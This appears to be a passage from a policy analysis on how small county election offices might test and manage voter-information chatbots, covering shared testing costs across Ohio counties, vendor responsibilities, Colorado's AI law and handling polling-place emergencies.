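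Sharing the work saves the most time. If each of Ohio's 88 counties ran its own 300-question test, they would spend 1,320 hours in total. Most of the answers are the same across the state, so state staff could test those once in 15 hours. Each county would then need perhaps an hour to check 20 local facts, such as its office hours and polling places. That would cut the total to 103 hours, and the three-person office would spend one hour instead of 15.

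A vendor is best placed to stop the chatbot from discussing candidates or following hidden instructions in a voter's message. It could also have the chatbot link to an official page when it can't find an answer there. But if the vendor changes the model in October, the county may not find out unless the contract requires the vendor to tell it.

Colorado's law would probably not apply to the office's chatbot. It excludes chatbots that only provide information, as long as they aren't intended for important decisions and a usage policy forbids using their answers to make them. It is also unclear whether a county counts as "a person doing business in Colorado," the act's definition of a deployer. A state that wanted the office to test its chatbot would need another rule, such as a directive from its chief election official.

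None of the four approaches helps when a burst pipe closes a polling place on election morning. Only the county's staff know about it, and they are busy finding another building. The office could reduce the danger beforehand by having the chatbot link to a page of polling places instead of giving an address, so that staff have only one page to correct, and by making sure all three employees know how to turn the chatbot off. It might also decide that a page of common questions and a phone number would serve voters well enough instead of a chatbot.
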